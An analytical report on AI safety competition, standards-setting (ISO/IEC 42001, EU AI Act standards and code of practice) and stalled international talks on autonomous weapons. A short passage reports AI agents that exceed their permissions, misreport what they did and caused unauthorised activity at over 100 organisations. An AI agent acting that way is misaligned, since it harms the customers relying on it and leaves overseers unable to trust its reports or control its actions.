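The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group whose staff contributed to Roussel and colleagues' model, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a company questionnaire. A panel of independent experts then graded eight companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, which included xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies, all got some form of D. No company got better than a D for planning how to control AI more capable than people.

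The institute wants much stricter rules than exist now, so its choice of indicators isn't neutral, although the experts, not its staff, decided the grades. The method also favours companies that publish a lot, because a panel can't credit careful work it doesn't know about. And the grades predate Anthropic's new policy and the 2026 pauses. The three companies with the best grades were also among the leaders in capability. Even with the limits of the grades, this counts against the simple story that the leaders got ahead by neglecting safety, but it may only mean that rich companies can afford to work on both safety and capability.

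### When competition rewards safety

A company that sells to businesses has commercial reasons to be careful. Bloomberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as fighting over a broader mix of business customers, and a bank or a hospital won't want an AI agent that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI gave roughly those faults as its reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Holding the model back served both safety and product quality, so OpenAI may not have sacrificed any long-term profit by doing so.

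Reputation and liability add to this. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and any of them could complain publicly, sue or take their business elsewhere. In Han and colleagues' model of a long race, this kind of exposure lets careful developers win.

Safeguards can also make a product possible. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, only to vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* cites OpenAI as saying that its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. OpenAI could hardly sell such a tool without some way to control access.

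Companies also copy each other's safety work, as they did with Anthropic's framework. GovAI adds that the companies' frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is probably the best evidence that one company's voluntary rules can raise standards elsewhere. But companies could copy Anthropic's conditional version as readily as they copied the original.

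How far competition encourages safety depends on who a failure would harm. Customers will pay for protection against harm to themselves, and they can often tell when they aren't getting it. They have less reason to pay for a precaution that stops a stranger from using the same model to make a weapon, and they can't see how a company contains its models during training. Competition therefore gives companies the least reason to take precautions against shared hazards, the precautions a common standard would most need to cover.

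Anthropic's promise to match a rival's better safeguards has a similar limit. It applies only if Anthropic could adopt the safeguard for no more than it cost the rival, and it doesn't oblige the company to delay anything. Inexpensive improvements, such as a better filter, could spread quickly between companies. A long test before every release would spread much less easily, because the first company to adopt it would have to wait while the others went ahead.

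## Why civilian standards bodies have moved slowly

A common standard could require every frontier developer to run the same long test before a release. The main international and European AI standards published by late 2026 deal with how a company organises its work and contain no such test.

### How a standard is made

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. An engineer from an AI company joins a committee of her national body, which can nominate her to an international working group. People from governments, universities, consultancies and charities can take part in the same way. The international work on AI belongs to SC 42, a subcommittee that ISO and the IEC created in 2017 under JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology. An American body runs SC 42's secretariat, and a Huawei employee chaired its first meeting, in Beijing.

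The default times below come from Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course by Norway's standards body.

| Stage | What happens | Time for voting and translation |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start | 12 weeks |
| Working draft | A group of experts writes the text | None |
| Committee draft | Committee members comment and try to agree | 8 weeks |
| Enquiry | All national bodies collect comments at home and vote | 8 weeks to translate, 12 to vote |
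| Final draft | A last vote, which ISO normally skips | 8 weeks if it happens |
| Publication | ISO issues the standard | None |

Voting and translation take 40 weeks even if nobody objects, and the whole process can take up to 36 months. A committee that already has a good text can go straight from proposal to enquiry and finish in as little as nine months. That is still slow for AI. The enquiry vote alone takes longer than the gap of less than 11 weeks between OpenAI's releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

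Under ISO's rules, a draft passes the enquiry stage if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 40 members vote yes or no and nobody else votes, 11 votes against are enough to stop a draft. No single government has a veto, and a company has to persuade several national bodies before it can block a draft.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

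SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI that any organisation providing or using AI can apply. British comments on the enquiry draft closed on 2 January 2023, according to the AI Standards Hub (2022), less than five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the committee had written the draft before most people had used a capable chatbot. ISO and the IEC published the standard on 18 December 2023, nine months after GPT-4 came out.

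A frontier developer that adopts the standard must make named people responsible for AI, assess the risks of AI and its effects on people, and audit its own work. An annex lists suggested objectives, such as safety, security and robustness, and possible sources of risk, including the level of automation. But the standard sets no limit on capability, specifies no test that a model must pass, and lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

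Anthropic announced in January 2025 that an outside body had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. Thirteen months later, the company dropped its promise to pause without breaching the standard, which had never required such a promise.

The European Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. It decided the standard was unsuitable, partly because the two texts define "risk" differently. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation usually judges against its own objectives. In the AI Act, it is the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage risks to its own objectives well while neglecting harm to people outside the company.

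### Europe's missed deadlines

The AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission requests these standards, and CEN and CENELEC write them through JTC 21, a joint committee they set up in 2021. The Commission then checks each standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, regulators must presume that a company following the standard meets the corresponding part of the law.

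The Commission rejected 42001 for Article 17, so it needed a new quality management standard, EN 18286. The timeline below shows the standard's progress alongside some frontier model releases. The deadlines come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, and the adoption date comes from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*.

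| Date | European standard | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | | GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards for high-risk AI | |
| April 2025 | First deadline passes | GPT-4.1 |
| May 2025 | | Claude Opus 4 |
| August 2025 | Second deadline passes | GPT-5 |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 | |
| September 2026 | | GPT-6 Astra |
| October 2026 | EN 18286 gains legal effect | |

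Companies can now use EN 18286 to show that they comply with Article 17, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *Horizon Scanner* (2026). In October 2026 JTC 21 was still working on all the other standards the Commission had requested, including one on risk management.

EN 18286 took 41 months from request to legal effect, which is slow compared with the pace of AI development but not with other European standards. In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms that it said would cut the average time from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The proposal also covers batteries and construction products, where a race to superintelligence is not a concern. The six-year average may not cover exactly the same stages as the 41 months, but the gap is large enough that rivalry in AI is unlikely to explain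 most of the delay.

Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, blames the delay on the complexity of the standards, limited resources, the need for a very diverse group to agree, and legal requirements that no existing international work covered. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, reported in 2024 that committees had struggled to agree on which standards to write and what each should cover. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

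In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up their work on standards. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and allowed a draft to skip its final vote if the public enquiry went well. Any comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next edition. Smith describes heated arguments among the experts over working methods and who could take part, and interprets them as a conflict between meeting the deadline and reaching broad agreement.

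### The Omnibus delay

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties that the standards were supposed to support. It moved the date for sensitive uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law's preamble lists late standards as one reason, along with member states' delays in setting up enforcement authorities.

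The new dates also give companies a reason to launch early, because a system already on sale before its date doesn't have to comply unless the company later changes its design significantly. The company can also keep selling new copies. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, as saying that a hiring system launched in time could stay outside the law indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that the incentive is strongest for the riskiest systems because they have the most obligations to avoid. Companies that update their products often may gain less, since a significant design change would end the exemption.

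### A quicker code for general-purpose models

None of these standards is specifically about frontier models. The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for them. JTC 21 therefore had no deadline for frontier models.

The Commission relies on a code of practice instead. Independent experts drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025, and about a thousand participants commented. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. A company that signs the chapter agrees to assess each such model for four kinds of danger: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The company must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and report its findings to the EU's AI Office. This resembles the companies' own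 safety frameworks, except that a regulator reads the reports.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the EU's full code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty and measures it thought went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest, especially the copyright chapter. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

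Companies that don't sign the code must still obey the AI Act and show their compliance another way. Signing doesn't bring the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would, and the Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect".

xAI accepted the code's safety chapter and rejected the others, which would be surprising if racing made companies avoid safety rules in particular. Meta's refusal fits that explanation better, because the company warned that the code would hold back frontier AI in Europe, but it objected to the code as a whole.

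The experts finished the code in a little over nine months, even though it deals with a newer technology than much of JTC 21's work and involved some of the world's largest AI companies. They consulted widely but didn't need national bodies to vote. This suggests that much of JTC 21's delay comes from its procedure. The code was also easier to write because it leaves the choice of test largely to the company, whereas the Commission expects a harmonised standard to have reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.

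### Government institutes and their joint tests

National AI institutes could develop the tests that a stricter standard would need. In the United States this is the job of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI tests companies' models under voluntary agreements, and the department has also told it to guard against foreign regulation that would burden American technology. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that rated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek behind American ones in performance and security. The findings may well be right, but Chinese officials have little reason to expect CAISI to be neutral in writing common tests.

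Nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. China isn't a member. For the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. In December 2025 the network adopted a new name that drops the word "safety" and stresses measurement and evaluation.

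The Llama exercise helps separate the causes of delay. Meta had made the model's weights public, so commercial secrecy was not a problem, and the three governments were on good terms. The institutes still found it hard to produce comparable results.

China's experience shows that a government can move much faster when its aim is narrower. TC260, its national committee for cybersecurity standards, published requirements for generative AI services in February 2024, less than five months after it released a draft for comment. An inspector can check the numbers in the document, which requires a company to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample to be acceptable. But the requirements mostly concern political and other prohibited content, which officials can define for themselves, whereas they cannot simply decree how capable a model must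 be before it can help someone build a biological weapon.

Technical cooperation with China does go on outside the network. Researchers from Beijing and Cambridge led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference. It had contributors from Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and the British Standards Institution, but none from an American frontier developer. The report assessed 24 countries and found most better at setting up institutions than at evaluating models or checking compliance. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

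### Difficulty, secrecy, influence and rivalry

Immature measurement is the best-supported explanation for the slow progress. It explains why friendly institutes struggled with an open model, and why 42001 and the code let companies choose their own criteria. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also write that the conditions that could trigger an AI catastrophe are still poorly understood. If Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold results carry over to AI, better measurement might make a standard easier to write and rivals more willing to accept it.

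The effect of commercial secrecy is harder to assess. It should matter most for frontier models, but Europe has not begun writing a standard for them, so there is little record of companies withholding information a committee needed.

Civilian standards bodies also work partly in secret. JTC 21's working documents are confidential, and under its code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes must not reveal one another's names or employers without consent. When Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the Commission who the experts worked for, officials replied that they held no such documents. The Commission also argues that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from standards. This secrecy protects a publishing business and has little to do with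 anyone's lead in AI. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

Confidentiality makes it hard to tell how much influence companies have. Corporate Europe Observatory says that a few large firms dominate the work. The Commission points to a survey of JTC 21's working groups in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The survey is inconclusive, because independent consultants may have AI companies as clients and don't have to disclose it. On the other hand, the working group that produced EN 18286 has a convenor from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms. The Commission also reasonably argues that strict conflict-of-interest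 rules would exclude the engineers who know most about the technology.

The evidence of lobbying over the law itself is clearer. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, another campaign group, calculated that 69 per cent of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 per cent with non-governmental organisations. But companies that lobby together for a delay are cooperating, and they may simply dislike regulation, as they would without a race. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, racing firms have a reason to want common limits.

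Rivalry between governments helps to explain CAISI's instructions and probably China's absence from the institutes' network. SC 42, which has both American and Chinese members, still published 42001, perhaps because neither country has to reveal secrets or give up its lead to agree on a management standard.

Rivalry between companies may affect what a standard contains more than how long it takes to write. A committee that works by consensus tends to publish what most members can accept, and members from a leading company would have good reason to resist a test that delayed every release by months. Minutes and early drafts could show whether anyone proposed such a test and who objected, but outsiders can't see those papers for JTC 21.

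### Where civilian law stops

Even a strict standard published on time under the AI Act would not bind armed forces. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies to private contractors as well as ministries. The Omnibus amended other parts of Article 2 but did not change this paragraph.

The AI Act's military exemption applies only when a system is supplied or used exclusively for military purposes. According to the Act's preamble, the provider of a system with both military and civilian purposes must comply with the law, although an army that uses the system for defence need not. A separate version built for the army alone is exempt. A company could therefore have to document and test its commercial product but have no obligations under the Act for a closely related military one.

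The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes defence: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention" (Article 3(4)). States also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law.

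The Council of Europe's founding statute has kept national defence outside its work since 1949, and the EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The negotiators inherited these limits, so neither exclusion is good evidence of an AI arms race. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also leave military AI out of their report, although they call it an important part of AI safety governance.

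Governments could narrow the gap without changing either law, because a defence ministry can write a civilian standard into its contracts. Neither law requires this, however, and the auditors who check commercial products may lack the security clearance to check classified ones.

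## Military robots and autonomous weapons: what states have and have not agreed

Armed forces already share technical standards that let an unmanned aircraft or robot from one manufacturer work with another's control station, radio or sensor. But no binding international standard covers how to test an autonomous weapon system, how reliable it must be or how much control people must keep over it. Civilian AI laws exempt defence, so such a standard would have to come from defence ministries or talks between states.

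### Standards for connecting machines

NATO members have an agreement on unmanned aircraft called STANAG 4586. It splits the software of a ground control station into a common core and a module for each type of aircraft. The core sends standard messages, and the module translates them into commands for that aircraft. An ally's control station can then share the aircraft at one of five levels:

1. It receives the aircraft's sensor data through another system.
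2. It receives the data directly from the aircraft.
3. It also controls the sensors or other payload.
4. It also flies the aircraft, except during launch and recovery.
5. It controls everything, including launch and recovery.

JAUS, the Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems, does a similar job for ground robots. It began as a US Defense Department project, and the engineering body SAE International now maintains it. JAUS defines messages such as a command to drive at a given speed or a report of the vehicle's position. Its rules also let a control station with higher authority take over a vehicle from another station. The US Army's interoperability profiles for ground robots specify which JAUS messages a vehicle must support and add requirements for connectors and radios. The army can then mount one company's robot arm on another company's vehicle.

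A robot could meet all these standards and still fire at the wrong target. NATO also has an airworthiness standard for larger unmanned aircraft, STANAG 4671, but it does not cover how the aircraft chooses what to attack.

Allies have good reasons to agree on message formats. They want to fight together and avoid depending on one supplier, and none gains from having the only incompatible drone. This makes choosing a format a coordination game, although they may argue over whose to use. A shared format also requires them to reveal only how a machine connects, not how well it works.

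A standard on testing or human control would put a state at a greater military disadvantage. Long tests delay a weapon when a rival may be about to field its own, and the results could show an enemy which decoys fool it. If a person must approve every strike, the weapon may be useless once the enemy jams its radio link. Cheating would also be easy, because a software update could remove the approval step without changing anything an inspector can see from outside.

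Fear of rivals can't be the whole explanation, since NATO members have no binding standard of this kind even among themselves. In 2021 the alliance adopted principles for using AI, including reliability, explainability and traceability, but didn't attach a test that a weapon must pass.

### What the United States, China and Russia have published

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and what counts as appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. The department must test weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapon systems before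 formal development and again before fielding.

Some defensive systems don't need this approval, such as those that protect a base from incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive is a department policy, so a defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress, although a 2023 law requires the department to tell Congress about changes. Other countries have no right to enforce it.

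China has published diplomatic papers but no comparable procedure for approving weapons. In 2018 it gave the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons a list of features that define a lethal autonomous weapon. The weapon had to be lethal, operate without any human intervention, be impossible to stop, be indiscriminate in its effects and be able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on it while developing autonomous weapons that humans can stop.

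Russia described its armed forces' approach to AI weapons in a 2023 paper for the same talks. In September 2026 its delegate said that human control was important but that each state should decide what form it takes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript that is not an official record. Under that approach, Russia and the United States could both promise human control and mean different things by it.

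### Negotiating by consensus

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A new protocol on autonomous weapon systems could make a common standard legally binding. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so, unlike an ISO draft, a proposal fails if one party formally objects.

In 2021 most parties at the convention's five-yearly review conference wanted to start negotiating a treaty. In *Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch mainly blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing negotiations. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it isn't neutral, but these states' later statements leave little doubt that they had reservations. The United States instead proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which attracted little support.

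Two years later the parties told a group of government experts to write elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the experts could work on the content before governments agreed whether it should be binding. The experts met for only 30 days in three years, on a timetable set by the parties, which must account for some of the delay. At their annual meeting in 2025, which lasted 31 minutes, the parties skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

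The need for consensus also affects the wording. On 3 September 2026, with a day and a half left, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, deleted a paragraph that dealt partly with manufacturing because neither "shall" nor "should" was acceptable. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records his explanation that some delegations couldn't accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

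### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September. It had agreed to stop the clock that evening, and the talks actually ended early on Saturday, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

The report contains a definition that the group had been unable to produce for years. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) describes it as covering one or more weapons, acting together, that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. On the last day, In den Bosch explained that whether a system is covered depends on what it can do, so a state can't avoid the definition by saying it designed the system for another purpose.

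According to the United Nations transcript of that day, he also distinguished between targets chosen by people and targets chosen by the machine. If an officer identifies a particular enemy formation and sends a weapon to attack it, the officer has chosen a "specific group of targets", which seems to place the attack outside the definition. If the officer instead sets the weapon to search for armoured vehicles and select which ones to hit, the definition covers the system. This distinction will be hard to apply when a formation disperses or a weapon can operate in either mode.

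The group agreed that human judgment and control are necessary to comply with the law of armed conflict. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise them directly or indirectly. Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that it doesn't require constant, direct control and allows a weapon to act on its own within limits that a person has authorised. "Human control" can therefore mean approving every shot or setting an area and a time limit beforehand.

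An earlier draft, from July, was much closer to a testing standard. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross, urged states to keep several of its provisions:

- testing in realistic and varied conditions
- weapons that identify and attack targets predictably and reliably
- operation that people can explain and trace afterwards
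- detailed measures for keeping human control

According to Human Rights Watch, the final version dropped predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, along with references to ethics and to design and development. States also narrowed its legal scope to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. Austria's delegate complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

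Losing the references to design and development matters for a common standard because most testing happens before a weapon reaches the battlefield. The report still includes measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and states must be able to understand the effects they expect it to have. But France, which welcomed the result, listed the technical features of tests among the subjects still to be settled, along with legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's freedom to change its own mission.

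Turkey stated that nothing in the report should require a state to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. If states withheld these, inspectors would have only a weapon's observed behaviour and whatever its owner chose to tell them, which may not be enough to establish how it would behave in other settings.

### A large majority and a weak mandate

The UN General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, but it can't create binding weapons law that way. States first vote in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then in the full Assembly. Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons*, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) and Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* give these results:

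| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views |
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | The same |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations |
| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiation of rules |

The majority in the 2026 committee vote was almost the same size as in 2023, but it supported a much stronger request. The five states that voted against it were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China was being deliberately ambiguous, since it says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe.

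Only some of the 163 supporters were pressing for a treaty under the convention. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that wanted to move to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. Those 70 are 55 per cent of its 128 parties, which would be a majority if the parties voted.

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed talks on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). In October the United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, while the Red Cross and campaign groups wanted a treaty within one year. The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

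The conference president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate". The new mandate still goes further than the previous one, under which the experts wrote only elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told Anews that a binding result remained possible. But the experts also work by consensus, so an opponent can block their recommendation in 2028 just as it could have blocked a treaty mandate in 2026.

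Around 100 countries supported binding rules at the conference, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News' *'Killer robots'*. Russia also delayed the talks over an issue unrelated to autonomous weapons. It objected to the rules of procedure, which forced organisers to cancel some formal meetings. Excélsior had reported earlier that Russia wanted to stop the European Union from using the conference to condemn its war in Ukraine.

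### Why some states resist a treaty

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It claimed that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm war does, but gave no evidence in its statement. India warned against rules that would hold back legitimate research or stigmatise a new technology, and said that states face different security conditions. It wanted the experts to keep deliberating and compare how countries apply the agreed elements. Turkey opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

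The American statement was more favourable to the process. The delegate praised the definition and the work on human judgment, but said that legal and technical questions needed several more years, more sessions each year and specialist subgroups. The United States also proposed that states voluntarily tell one another how they apply the law to these weapons. Truthful reports could give states some of the assurance that players in a stag hunt need, but a voluntary system lets each state leave out the weapons it most wants to hide.

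A protocol to the convention binds only states that accept it, so a state that opposes one could let it pass and not join. That state might still prefer to block the protocol, because a treaty can bring pressure on states that don't join and, over time, influence customary law, which can bind them anyway. Turkey was evidently concerned about customary law, since it put on record that accepting the September text didn't mean recognising it as settled customary law.

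In February 2026, Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments were caught in a "prisoner's dilemma" between setting limits and keeping up with adversaries, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The list of opponents fits this description fairly well, as it includes several of the largest military powers. But their public arguments are mostly about law and the need for more work. A state worried about losing a lead could use those arguments as cover, and so could one that simply dislikes international limits on its forces, so the votes and speeches are not enough to tell these motives apart.

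Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate the treaty among themselves, as other states did for landmines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch recommended this in 2021. Leaving would remove the veto, but the states with the most advanced weapons might not join, and a treaty without them would do little to ease a race between them. South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere for much the same reason.

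### Whether existing law is enough

All sides accept that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapon systems. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. Russia and the United States argue that these duties are sufficient. If a commander can't tell whether a weapon will strike soldiers or civilians, the law already forbids launching it, whatever technology it uses. A special treaty might become outdated, or prohibit a weapon that would kill fewer civilians than the alternatives.

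The Red Cross replies that these weapons make the existing duties harder to fulfil. The person who activates one may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a weapon that targets people would not risk attacking civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers, and it wants such weapons banned.

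It also wants to limit autonomous weapon systems to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but not after it returns to civilian use. A weapon trained to attack the bus may not detect this change in status, which is much less likely to happen to a tank. Earlier drafts of the expert group's text contained this limit, but the July draft did not.

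Existing law covers autonomous weapons, as Russia and the United States say, but it doesn't give states a common standard. It sets no maximum error rate for target recognition and no minimum period of testing, so two forces could apply the duty of precaution in good faith while one tests a weapon for a week and the other tests the same weapon for a year. States may also have different legal duties. Turkey pointed out that it hasn't joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons, and that it would conduct reviews only according to its own obligations. The United States hasn't joined the protocol either, though it reviews weapons under its own policy.

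If states turned the September elements into a binding protocol without adding to them, engineers would still have no test to run or score to reach. The ban on weapons that target people would change more, because it depends less on measuring how well a system performs. For most other weapons, whether the rules are binding may matter less than whether states restore the detail on testing and reliability that they removed.

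### Declarations at the military AI summits

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits avoid the consensus problem because each government decides for itself whether to endorse the final, non-binding document. The first two rows below come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by RSIS, a Singaporean research institute.

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
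|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 on the day, 45 by July | No | No |

Eighty-five states attended the meeting at A Coruña. The official list in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) includes Britain, France, Pakistan, Turkey and Ukraine. Ukraine was fighting a war in which drones were central, so military danger doesn't stop a government from endorsing general principles. A government in that position might be less willing to accept a rule that kept a useful weapon out of service.

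Support probably fell for several reasons. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate, and Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. RSIS adds that the summit took place later than planned and lost momentum. Competition between Washington and Beijing would better explain why those two stayed away than why dozens of smaller countries did.

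The document's 20 principles include human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and robust testing. It omits a proposal by the summits' own expert commission for a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons. RSIS considers the omission unsurprising because every nuclear-armed state had opposed or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear risk.

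The United States had started a separate initiative at the 2023 summit, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it say they should test military AI throughout its life, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by 2024, but China and Russia had not. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that provision before launching the revised text in November 2023.

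Neither declaration gives one state a right to inspect another's weapons or see its test results. States that endorse the A Coruña document agree to share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security", and each government decides what that permits.

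## Secret defence programmes, past and present

Governments were already arguing over what to reveal to one another in 1946, when the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a common rule for atomic energy.

### The Baruch Plan

Only the United States had atomic bombs in 1946. It didn't want to give them up without knowing that nobody else was building any, and the Soviet Union didn't want foreign inspectors on its territory. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the talks on international control of atomic weapons for lessons about later technologies such as AI.

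In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior American science administrators, warned the secretary of war that too much secrecy could lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union. They advised him that other countries could catch up within four years. They wanted to share scientific information with all countries and keep only manufacturing and military details secret.

The most detailed plan was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, drafted largely by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. It assumed inspections alone would not be enough, so it proposed a United Nations authority to own and run the dangerous parts of the industry. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would be far behind if the arrangement collapsed. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the talks, made the plan tougher and more favourable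 to business before presenting it in June. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a different plan a few days later.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the industry | UN authority owns mines, refineries and dangerous plants | UN authority runs dangerous activities; private firms mine and refine | States keep their industries but may not make or use atomic weapons |
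| American bombs | Handed over in phases once the authority exists | Given up late in the process, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months |
| Response to cheating | Relies mainly on openness and cooperation | Swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | Each state's own laws, with the veto kept |

In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

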